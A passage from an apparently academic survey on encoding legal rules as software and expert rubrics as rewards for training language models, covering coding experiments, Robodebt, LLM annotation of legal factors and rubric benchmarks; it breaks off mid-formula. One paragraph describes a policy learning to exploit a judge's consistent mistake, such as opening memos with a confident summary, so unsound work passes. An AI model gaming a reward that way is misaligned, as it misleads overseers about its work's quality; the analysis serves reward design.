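Some of the differences between the coders can change the legal outcome. One provision grants a right over certain works "other than a computer program". The first coder wrote a single rule requiring that the work not be a computer program. The second wrote a general rule and a separate exception that overrides it. Witt and colleagues accept both as technically sound. But in this logic a rule applies only once its conditions are established, so if nobody says whether the work is a computer program, the right doesn't apply under the first version but does under the second. In Carneades' terms, the first coder wrote an ordinary premise and the second an exception, which places the burden of proof on different parties.

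Another provision lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two of the three coders encoded these as obligations. In the rules Witt and colleagues print, only one coder mentions how substantial the copied part is, although the others may have dealt with it elsewhere.

The coders also split terms differently. One treated "research or study" as a single atom, while another divided it into eight. Witt and colleagues prefer the finer version here because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. A later Australian study, Burdon (2024), distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory "mindsets" that lead people to interpret the same instrument differently.

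### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy provision

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, chose a provision whose structure no court disputes, so they could tell which encodings were wrong. The provision lists debts that survive bankruptcy in the United States, including debts for fraud, domestic support such as child support, and student debt, unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Courts consider each debt separately, so a person who owes both child support and a student loan needs a separate answer for each.

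Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build a web tool that asks users about their situation and tells them whether the provision applies. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Only two tools, one from each group, advised correctly on all three kinds of debt. Adding a law student clearly did not solve the problem, though there were too few teams to rule out a small benefit.

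Several computer scientists read the list as a chain of conditions. Some concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling as a student. One of them said this didn't seem right but followed what the text seemed to say. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy at all.

The law students mostly understood the provision, but left out part of it when they wrote instructions for their partners. One drew a flowchart that stopped as soon as the user reported a fraud debt, so the tool never asked about student loans. When another objected to how a tool behaved, the programmer pointed to the written outline and said any problem must be in the questions. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

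In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student read court decisions aloud, learned what each program file did, and then gave instructions in a form close to code. The pair of computer scientists that succeeded did so by arguing over the provision, after one of them looked it up and challenged the other's reading.

"Undue hardship" is open-textured, and courts apply two different tests to it. The teams dealt with it in these ways:

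| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the phrase and left it to the user | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Omitted the exception | 1 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests stricter | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The law students believed that computers need sharp categories, and the ones they wrote made the test harder for debtors to meet. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but courts allow debtors a little more than that, such as a television or a pet.

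Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists agreed that court clerks could use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students did. The participants were students and recent graduates working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against extending the results to experienced firms with large budgets. But similar errors occur in working systems. Escher and colleagues cite a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared nowhere in the law.

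### Robodebt: a correct calculation of the wrong thing

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that an automated system took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

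Let *y<sub>i</sub>* be a person's income in fortnight *i*, *Y* the total for the year, and *b(y)* the benefit due to someone with fortnightly income *y*. Over the fortnights in which the person claimed, the two calculations are

$$\text{benefit due}=\sum_i b(y_i),\qquad \text{benefit due after averaging}=\sum_i b\!\left(\frac{Y}{26}\right)$$

Suppose, with invented rates, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims $600 for each of the other 13 fortnights. Averaging the year's income puts it at $1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $200. The calculation produces an overpayment of $400 for each fortnight on benefits, or $5,200 in total, although the person owes nothing.

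Averaging works for people whose earnings are the same all year. An expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme wrote in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not have steady earnings, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year differ.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in 2023 that averaging was neither accurate nor compliant with the Social Security Act. In a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, its report rejects the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt. The passage also criticises internal legal advice that seemed to assume anyone with such a debt must have failed to report a change in income, which added an accusation of misconduct to an already unsound inference.

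The fault lay in the rule that officials had chosen. The computer presumably divided by 26 correctly every time, so a better logic engine would have produced the same debts. Officials had been warned, although Witt and colleagues describe the legal errors as encoded "inadvertently". LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the social services department raised the need for new legislation in January and February 2015, and that the proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the use of averaging.

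Encoding the Act itself might have exposed the problem. The nationality program prompts the user for any condition that no rule defines. An encoding of the benefit rules would have prompted for income in each fortnight, which a yearly total could not supply. The officials would then have had to obtain payslips or write an averaging rule, and a lawyer could have seen that such a rule had no basis in the Act.

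The Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) includes 57 recommendations. One is that government departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Another is that the benefits agency document whom it intends to exclude from a compliance programme and include the mechanism for excluding them in the technical specification.

### Systems that stayed in use

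Leith maintains that anything sold as a working legal expert system is, on inspection, unused, over-promoted and little better than a checklist. Tax and benefits systems are an exception to the claim that these systems go unused. Tax software such as TurboTax has gone through decades of releases, and government agencies in France routinely run rule-based programs.

*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for legislation. According to the paper, lawyers at those agencies write a detailed specification of the statute, and programmers turn the specification into code, often without going back to the statute. The law students' flowcharts served as the specification in the bankruptcy experiment. Catala puts the statute and the code side by side in one document, so a lawyer can check each passage against the lines that implement it. The language also lets programmers state a general rule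 and attach exceptions to it, as statutes do. When its designers encoded the French family benefits, they found a bug in the official program. They expect programmers to write the code while lawyers watch and review it.

JusticeBot, a tool for landlords and tenants in Quebec, shows what a program can do with vague terms. Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023), in *JusticeBot*, report that thousands of people have used it. Under Quebec's civil code, a landlord can end a lease if the tenant is more than three weeks late with the rent, or is frequently late and this causes the landlord serious injury. With 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that does not, the rule is

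$$\text{termination}=\max(\text{three weeks late},\;\text{frequently late}\times\text{serious injury})$$

The code does not define "frequently". JusticeBot asks the user whether the rent was frequently late and shows summaries of decided cases, including one in which seven late payments in 12 months were enough and one in which two in three months were not. It asks about serious injury only if the user answers yes. At the end it shows the outcomes of similar cases, and in some of these the tenant kept the lease but was ordered to pay on the first of the month. Leith would probably call this a well-annotated decision tree. The number of users does not show how often they answer the questions correctly.

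The programs that lasted mostly work with facts that people have recorded or can count, such as wages, dates and late payments. Using recorded facts is not enough on its own, since Robodebt also used recorded earnings, but for the wrong period. The lasting programs also have someone to maintain them, and the better designs let a lawyer distinguish the statute from the programmer's interpretation of it.

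### What a rubric's author inherits

A rubric also encodes expert rules, and its author makes the same kinds of choice. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that code is always more specific than the legal provision it implements, so developers build their own interpretation into it. Suppose the author of the trade-secret rubric, wanting a criterion that is easy to check, replaces "reasonable measures" with "identifies at least three secrecy measures". An accurate memo on Mason's case would fail because he had only two. Like the poverty line in the bankruptcy tools, the number three is easy to apply but has no basis in the law. The author could instead keep "reasonable measures" and give the judge short examples of analyses that pass and fail, as JusticeBot does for "frequently".

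Omitted exceptions are harder to notice than badly worded criteria. If the rubric never mentions reverse engineering, a memo that overlooks it can score 1.00. Failure score retention would not reveal the gap, because it fails only criteria already on the list. A second lawyer could write a rubric for the same problem without seeing the first, and the two lawyers could then compare their rubrics. The copyright experiment suggests that agreeing on terms early helps the texts match, but working separately first is better for finding omissions, since people who start from a shared list may leave out the same things.

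When the law changes, the developers of an expert system can edit a rule and release the program again. The designer of a rubric has to edit the rubric and then retrain any policy already trained on it. Until then, the policy may keep giving advice that the old rubric rewarded. Recording the provision and date behind each criterion would at least show which criteria an amendment affects.

A reward, like a debt of $5,200, can also look more exact than the judgements behind it. The trade-secret rubric gives weights of 2, 3, 3 and 2 to identifying the secret, analysing secrecy, analysing the taking and assessing damages. A memo that omits only the first scores 0.80, and one that omits only the third scores 0.70. Another lawyer might reasonably choose weights of 3, 3, 2 and 2, which would reverse the ranking. Training on either rubric would favour one memo because of a choice on which competent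 lawyers differ. The designer can score a sample of memos under both sets of weights and treat any pair whose ranking reverses as a tie.

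## Can language models recognise factors and follow their hierarchy? 2022 to 2026

In CATO and most of its successors, a person read each case and marked the factors it contained. This limited how many cases a program could use. When SMILE marked the factors instead, IBP's predictions became much worse. Language models can now attempt this task from written instructions alone. A rubric's judge does similar work on memos.

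### Marking factors in court opinions

A group that includes Kevin Ashley has tested models on American cases in which police stopped a driver and then held the car until a drug-sniffing dog arrived. The police need reasonable suspicion to do this, and courts consider factors such as nervousness, odd travel plans and strong air fresheners. In 2022 Gray, Savelka and colleagues, in *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors*, had seven people with law school training mark 19 such factors in 211 opinions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

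$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of labels on which two people agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. After 10 to 15 hours of training, the annotators averaged 0.57.

The team then trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on the corrected labels. It recognised common factors fairly well but missed some rare ones, such as an expensive car. It also had trouble distinguishing sentences that report a factor, such as the driver looking nervous, from similarly worded sentences about how little weight nervousness deserves. A rubric's judge faces the same difficulty when a memo explains the law of reverse engineering without applying it to the client's facts.

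A year later, in *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 almost the same guidelines as the human annotators, without training it further. The table compares the labels from GPT-4 and two law students with an expert's.

| Annotator | Same label for a sentence | Kappa | Overlap of factors per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Students working alone | 91% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
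| Students shown GPT-4's labels | 90% | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The first column is misleading because about 90% of the labels are "no factor", so a program that always gave that answer would match about 90% of them without finding a single factor. Kappa can understate agreement when one label is so common, and GPT-4 scored 0.77 on an alternative measure. The last column is the most relevant for a program that reasons from factors. It shows the number of factors on both lists divided by the number on at least one. By that measure, GPT-4 was a useful assistant but could not yet replace the students.

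In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) also asked language models to propose the list of factors. They then trained a standard statistical model to predict from the marked factors whether the court had found reasonable suspicion. The scores below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the list | Marked by an expert | Marked by Llama 3 | Marked by GPT-4o |
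|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Model, refined by a person | not tested | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Model, refined by a model | not tested | near 0 | 0.20 |

With the experts' list, Llama's labels were almost as useful as the expert's own. The test set had only about 35 cases, so small gaps mean little, but the lists that models had refined did clearly worse. All the new lists, including the one a person had refined, included the officer's training and experience as a factor. This affects whether a court believes the officer, but it is not a ground for suspecting the driver. Opinions mention it often, which is probably why the models picked it up. A designer who has a model draft criteria from good memos should expect some to describe common phrases rather than legal merit. Models can also find factors that people missed. One proposed disguise, after a case in which the police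 were suspicious of boxes in Christmas wrapping.

### How far to trust agreement

The form of the prompt can change a judge's answers even when the criterion stays the same. Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data*, had GPT-4 rate how well sentences from opinions explained a statutory term. GPT-4 did about as well as the better law students. But when the prompt contained many sentences at once and asked for brief reasons, accuracy fell from 46% to 29%. Narrowing the definition of one overused label raised accuracy to 55% with the first prompt and 46% with the second. A designer should test the judge with the exact prompt that training will use.

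Newer models are still better at judging whether something is present than how good it is. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 with human annotators as judges of legal reasoning about European human rights cases. The model and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step in the reasoning occurred, but their rankings of how thoroughly it was done had a correlation of only 0.16. The annotators' agreement with each other on thoroughness was barely above chance, which the paper attributes to the narrow range of their scores. Nearly every answer contained the steps, so the 97% agreement shows little about whether the model would notice a missing one.

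Criteria that require counting are also hard to apply consistently. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 legal submissions and agreed on the number for only one, because one assistant divided the text more finely. With a criterion such as "gives at least three arguments", the reward would therefore depend on how the judge counts.

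Adding more judges may not help much. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) reports that three models labelling privacy policies agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. Yet the method's labels were right for 81% of the passages on which human annotators were unanimous, and for only 58% of those on which they split. If three judges each err 20% of the time, a majority vote errs about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all make the same mistakes.

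Letting the judge answer "unknown" could be more useful. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions, and the models were less certain on questions on which the human annotators disagreed. A designer could have a lawyer review the criteria that often get this answer.

### Three tasks on CATO's hierarchy

Once the factors are known, a lawyer still has to decide which differences between two cases matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this step separately. They gave models pairs of trade-secret cases already reduced to four factors each, and a program computed the right answers from fixed rules. For the two harder tasks, the models also received CATO's hierarchy. Bench-Capon's cases *Deceived*, which the plaintiff won, and *Bribed*, which is undecided, are the right size to illustrate the tasks.

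1. **List the distinctions.** A distinction is a strength of the precedent's winner that the new case lacks, or a strength of the precedent's loser that only the new case has. Here they are the deception (F26p) in *Deceived* and the possibility of reverse engineering (F16d) in *Bribed*.
2. **Assess one distinction.** A lawyer can emphasise it if the other case has no support for some higher concern that it supports. The opponent can downplay it if another factor in the other case supports such a concern. The plaintiff in *Bribed* can downplay the missing deception by pointing to the bribery.
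3. **List all the significant distinctions.** These are the ones that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay. *Bribed* has none, because the public availability of the information in *Deceived* (F24d) also offsets F16d. Without the bribery, the missing deception would be significant.

Some links in the hierarchy are weak, and an opposing factor with a strong link to the same concern blocks them. Support counts as effective only if nothing blocks it. Let *A(d)* be the set of concerns and issues that distinction *d* effectively supports. Since a single match is enough to downplay *d*, the rules reduce to

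$$d \text{ is significant} \iff A(d)\neq\emptyset \text{ and the other case effectively supports nothing in } A(d)$$

A model therefore has to check every concern and issue above every distinction, and one overlooked link can make the answer wrong. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B labelled identical products (F18p) a significant distinction because it found nothing comparable in the precedent. It missed that invasive techniques (F22p) supported the same issue through another path in the hierarchy. The third task gives no partial credit for a list with one mistake.

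The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 253 pairs per task. Thinking tokens are the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Thinking tokens, task 3: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 23 | 6,126 / 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 86 | 22 | 7,371 / 6,896 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 100 | 79 | 34 | 15,393 / 16,134 |
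| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 77 | 23 | 3,607 / 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 65 | 11 | 15,263 / 15,290 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 100 | 30 | 0 | none |

The third task is harder than repeating the second for each distinction. GPT-5 misjudged 7.9% of single distinctions, and two cases with four factors each have at most eight distinctions. At that rate, it would get at most 8 × 7.9%, or 63%, of the pairs wrong, even if each mistake fell on a different pair. That would leave at least 37% right, but it got only 23% right. Keeping track of several distinctions at once may have caused the extra errors. Zhang's team generated separate pairs for each task, so the pairs in the third may also have been harder.

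Zhang and colleagues emphasise that models reasoned at greater length when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on both harder tasks. A difficult problem can both take longer and produce more errors, so the pattern does not show that long reasoning causes mistakes. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that reasoning helps a great deal.

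All six models date from 2025. There seem to be no published results on these tasks for the much stronger models of late 2026, so the scores are little evidence of how well a judge built on one of them would do. A designer could easily test such a judge, because a program generates both the problems and the answers.

### Factors inside the models

A model may label a passage correctly because it recognised that a competitor could take the product apart, or just because the passage contains the words "reverse engineering", and the label does not show which. In October 2026 Zhang and Ashley looked for CATO's 26 factors in the internal activity of three small open models. As a model reads a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from a weighted sum of these numbers whether a given factor was present.

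The study used 7,893 short passages written by a language model, 901 of them without any factor. For every factor in every model, the probe scored a passage with the factor above one without it at least 99.8% of the time. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words was also almost perfect. The result therefore shows that the models contain information about the factors, but not that they represent each legal idea separately from its usual wording.

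Zhang and Ashley then used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's numbers down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. The best single feature for each factor ranked about 95% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 53% to 58% for five random features. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best sign both that others could reverse-engineer the product (factor F16d) and that the defendant had done so (factor F25d). The first factor bears on the value of the secret and the second on whether the defendant used improper means, so a judge that confuses them could credit a memo for the wrong defence. Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the models rely on these features when they answer, but they suggest doing so by suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the output changes.

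### Arguing from cases nobody has coded

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried to avoid coding old cases in advance. Their cases are invented credit-card applications with up to ten factors, five for approval and five against. A language model is given the factors of a new application, reads each old case, and decides whether those factors cover everything in it. If they do, the model extracts the old case's factors for use by a program based on Dung's argumentation frameworks. The program starts from a default outcome, such as rejection. An old case with the opposite outcome attacks the default, and a more specific old case can attack that one.

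The researchers compared this method with a single prompt that contained all the cases. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with rejection as the default. The last row is the estimated accuracy of a rule that ignores the cases and always reverses the default.

| Factors in the new application | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model plus argumentation program | 24% | 42% | 74% | 84% | 98% |
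| Better of two single prompts | 64% | 66% | 52% | 36% | 28% |
| Always reversing the default | 27% | 48% | 74% | 94% | 100% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. The last row suggests another explanation. With *n* factors, the new application covers a random old case with probability 2<sup>*n*−10</sup>. If half of the ten old cases have the opposite outcome, and attacks between old cases are rare, the default should fall with probability

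$$1-\left(1-2^{\,n-11}\right)^{10}$$

The combined method does about as well as always reversing the default. This fits the researchers' observation that the models tended to treat old cases as covered when they were not. With ten factors, this mistake is impossible because the list covers every case. Accuracy may therefore have risen only because the question put to the model became easier.

That question was hard because a case is covered only if it contains nothing outside the list. A judge checking that a memo "contains no legal errors" must likewise confirm that something is absent. The models were better at finding factors that were present, and about 80% of factor extractions were correct for old cases that were in fact covered. With the single prompts, the models sometimes just counted the positive and negative factors, even when instructed to ignore which side each factor favoured.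 A judge asked for one overall grade may also just take a flat sum of the criteria.

### Leaving the relations to code

The program that produced the answers for Zhang and colleagues' third task applies its rules exactly. A reward designer can likewise have the judge score each criterion separately and use ordinary code to apply the prerequisites, alternatives and exceptions. This avoids the errors models make when they track many relations at once. However, it does not correct the judge's scores, and the credit-card experiment shows how one biased answer can determine everything the code calculates from it.

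Scoring a memo can also be harder than annotating a court opinion. An annotator only has to recognise a court's statement that a driver was nervous, while a grader scoring "analyses the secrecy measures correctly" has to determine whether the analysis is right.

None of these studies used the labels as a reward, and the texts, such as the court opinions that GPT-4 labelled, did not change in response to them. A policy in training, however, changes its memos to earn more credit. Random mistakes by the judge mostly slow training down, but the policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of the memos that lack a sound secrecy analysis, and every memo it wrongly passes opens with a confident summary. If the policy learns to open every memo that way, the judge could pass nearly all of the policy's unsound analyses, even though its accuracy on the original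 memos has not changed.

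## Expert rubrics become training rewards, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, researchers at the University of Washington asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should answer legal questions from the public. They wanted judgments on particular cases to complement general principles in guiding AI models. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out four steps: collect questions, have experts name the factors a good answer depends on, vary those factors in the questions, and ask the public which answers are appropriate.

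### Lawyers name what an answer depends on

The 33 starting questions came from a legal-advice forum on Reddit and from legal practice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company collects and sells data on millions of American users, and asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The experts said the answer depends on where the company operates, whether minors play the game, what data it collects, whether its advertisers also collect data, and how its terms of service are worded. They called these "dimensions", meaning anything about a question that affects which answer is appropriate. In HYPO, by contrast, each dimension favoured one side of a dispute.

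GPT-4 then rewrote the question, changing one dimension at a time. For the advertisers, it wrote three versions, in which they collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it with the company. HYPO had varied cases in a similar way, but only after someone had coded the facts. Members of the public would then rate five types of answer, ranging from a refusal to a follow-up question, for appropriateness and possible harm.

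*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) identified 25 dimensions in the same workshops. In a rubric, most of these would be activation conditions. For example, a criterion on children's privacy law applies only if minors play the game. If the owner has not said whether they do, a good lawyer asks. Some of the experts suggested that chatbots also use follow-up questions to draw out the facts. The experts generally wanted chatbots to provide information instead of legal verdicts.

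Chatbots have since become more likely to give legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) covers 23 models dating from 2023 onwards. Attorneys reviewed a sample of conversations and criticised the models for failing to elicit relevant facts. Training cannot correct this if every prompt contains all the facts. A rubric's author could leave a decisive fact out of some prompts and give credit for asking about it.

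*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the project with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. A model told to be fair has to take the meaning of "fair" from its training data, whereas a set of decided cases shows what the people who chose them consider fair. But any two cases are alike in countless ways, and the experts' dimensions are the only guide to which similarities matter. Caputo objects that relying on these dimensions leaves out other groups' views before the public has any say, and proposes that the public choose the principles and judge examples of their application.

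The objection is stronger for some dimensions than for others. How cautious a chatbot should be with a vulnerable user is partly a question of values, on which lawyers have no special authority. But the game company's location matters because privacy law differs between states, and a public vote on principles would not change that. The team had not yet trained a model with its cases when Caputo described the project. Caputo later began working with the team.

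### From reference answers to rewards

Gunjal and colleagues did train models on criteria, but language models wrote most of the rubrics because few expert-written ones existed. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts with reference answers. For each prompt, a model turned the reference answer into a list of criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. The researchers told the model to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and it wrote 7.5 on average.

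One published example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but a safe first dose is about 150 mEq. The table condenses the rubric and adds the fixed weights that Gunjal's team used for weighted sums.

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
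| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not mention the risk of overcorrection, if it recommends the full dose | Pitfall | 0.9 |

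An answer that recommends the full 780 mEq, five times the recommended dose, could still earn 2.4 of 5.3 points, or 0.45, for the formula, the calculation and the patient's data. Similarly, the trade-secret memo that skipped the secrecy analysis kept most of its credit because its other parts still earned points.

Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake earns points, but this pitfall describes the mistake itself. That wording fits the dataset's weight of -1 but not the fixed weight of +0.9, so a judge that read the criterion literally would raise the dangerous answer's score from 0.45 to 0.62 because the answer contains no warning. The pitfall also applies only "if it recommends the full dose", and the formula cannot drop the criterion when that condition is false.

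Gunjal's team trained a small Qwen model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The best version used implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall rating based on the rubric, instead of explicit aggregation, the weighted sum. Compared with training on an overall rating without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some of the gain on HealthBench may come from training on a similar kind of grading, since HealthBench itself uses rubrics, but this cannot explain the smaller gain on the multiple-choice questions.

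A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| What the model learned from | Test score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

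The human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer, even though the test used clinicians' rubrics. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer did about as well as showing the judge the reference answer. Expert knowledge seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model turned it into criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested rubrics with parts removed. Keeping only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the category labels gave 38.8%. Two apparently similar runs with full rubrics had scored 35.9% and 37.2%, so differences of a point or two mean little. The experiment provides no evidence that ranking criteria by importance helped.

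Scale AI, where Gunjal's team worked, also used the method to train a small model on 51 legal cases. The model's score on a test set rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, while GPT-4.1, a larger model without this training, scored 76.92%. The company says the test set had 41 cases, but these percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39. A gain of three correct answers is weak evidence that the method works on legal cases.

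Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, had a model generate questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, without human annotation. The judge could see the source passage while grading, but the policy could not see it when answering. They also give a mathematical reason to score criteria separately. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, average zero and have the same variance τ², the variance of the error in the reward is

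$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the trade-secret rubric, with weights of 2, 3, 3 and 2, *M*<sub>eff</sub> is 100/26, or about 3.8, so the error variance is about a quarter of what a single equally noisy rating would have. A hard gate reduces this benefit. If the damages credit depends on the secrecy score, an error on secrecy affects up to half the reward instead of 30%, and *M*<sub>eff</sub> falls to about 2.4 for a nearly perfect memo. As Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge, errors that the judge makes consistently across criteria do not average out under either design.

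### What the experts' rubrics record

Several groups had experts write rubrics to test models. The legal AI company Harvey compiled one such set, BigLaw Bench, in 2024 and keeps most of it private (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *JudgmentBench*).

| Rubric set | Who wrote the criteria | Tasks | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | 5,000 conversations | About 48,000 |
| PRBench | 182 law and finance professionals | 1,100, including 500 legal | 19,356, including 9,092 legal |
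| BigLaw Bench | Legal experts, with review by others | 100, of which 30 are public | 393 for the public tasks |

PLawBench, a 2026 benchmark of practical legal work, also grades with rubrics.

The sets record different information about each criterion. HealthBench reports results on five broad aspects of quality. PRBench gives each criterion a weight, one of six levels of importance, and a category such as legal accuracy or handling uncertainty. BigLaw Bench awards points for structure, style and substance, and deducts points for invented facts, irrelevant material and other faults. None of these labels links one criterion to another, so a prerequisite or an exception can appear only in a criterion's wording.

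PRBench comes closest to recording such links. Akyürek and colleagues reserve their lowest weights, -8 to -10, for errors that "render the response fundamentally invalid". That describes a veto, but the penalty is only subtracted from the score. In a rubric with 100 positive points, an otherwise perfect answer with one such error still scores at least 0.90. Akyürek and colleagues also had to avoid overlapping criteria, so that a model does not lose points twice for the same mistake. This rule makes it harder to deduct extra points when an answer lacks a prerequisite.

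Experts agreed more readily on PRBench's criteria than on whether answers met them. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but when two experts graded the same answers, their kappa was only 0.59. Two of the three models tested as judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

### Fifty-one lawyers judge the same work in two ways

Yang and colleagues tested whether expert rubrics rank legal work correctly, and whether lawyers do better by just choosing between two outputs. They used BigLaw Bench's 30 public tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. One task was to draft counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and another was to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour.

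The researchers built quality differences into the outputs so that neither method would define quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", applied to six attributes: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 answers per level for each task. As a check, they had GPT-5.4 compare outputs in pairs. It chose excellent outputs over good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good over intermediate ones in 67.

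The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

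For each task, the researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level. They turned the comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level *a* a strength θ<sub>a</sub> and fits the strengths to the lawyers' choices:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a}+e^{\theta_b}}$$

They then measured the rank correlation between each ranking and the intended one, where 1 means the same order and -1 means the reverse.

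| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgments favouring the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations exaggerate the difference between two individual judgments because they pool many lawyers' views. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently chose the higher level with probability 0.669, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps rubric scores only if the average score rises with quality, but excellent outputs had a higher average score than intermediate ones in only 57% of tasks. The second row of the table is the better guide to training, where a reward usually depends on one judge's reading of each answer.

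### Length, ties and penalties

A serious weakness of the comparisons is that the higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so lawyers could have found the intended order just by choosing the longer text. Yang's team therefore regenerated the weaker output in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the original lawyers judge 300 such pairs. The share of choices for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

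To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, the researchers assumed that reversing the lengths reverses the effect of length, *L*, and leaves everything else, *Q*, unchanged:

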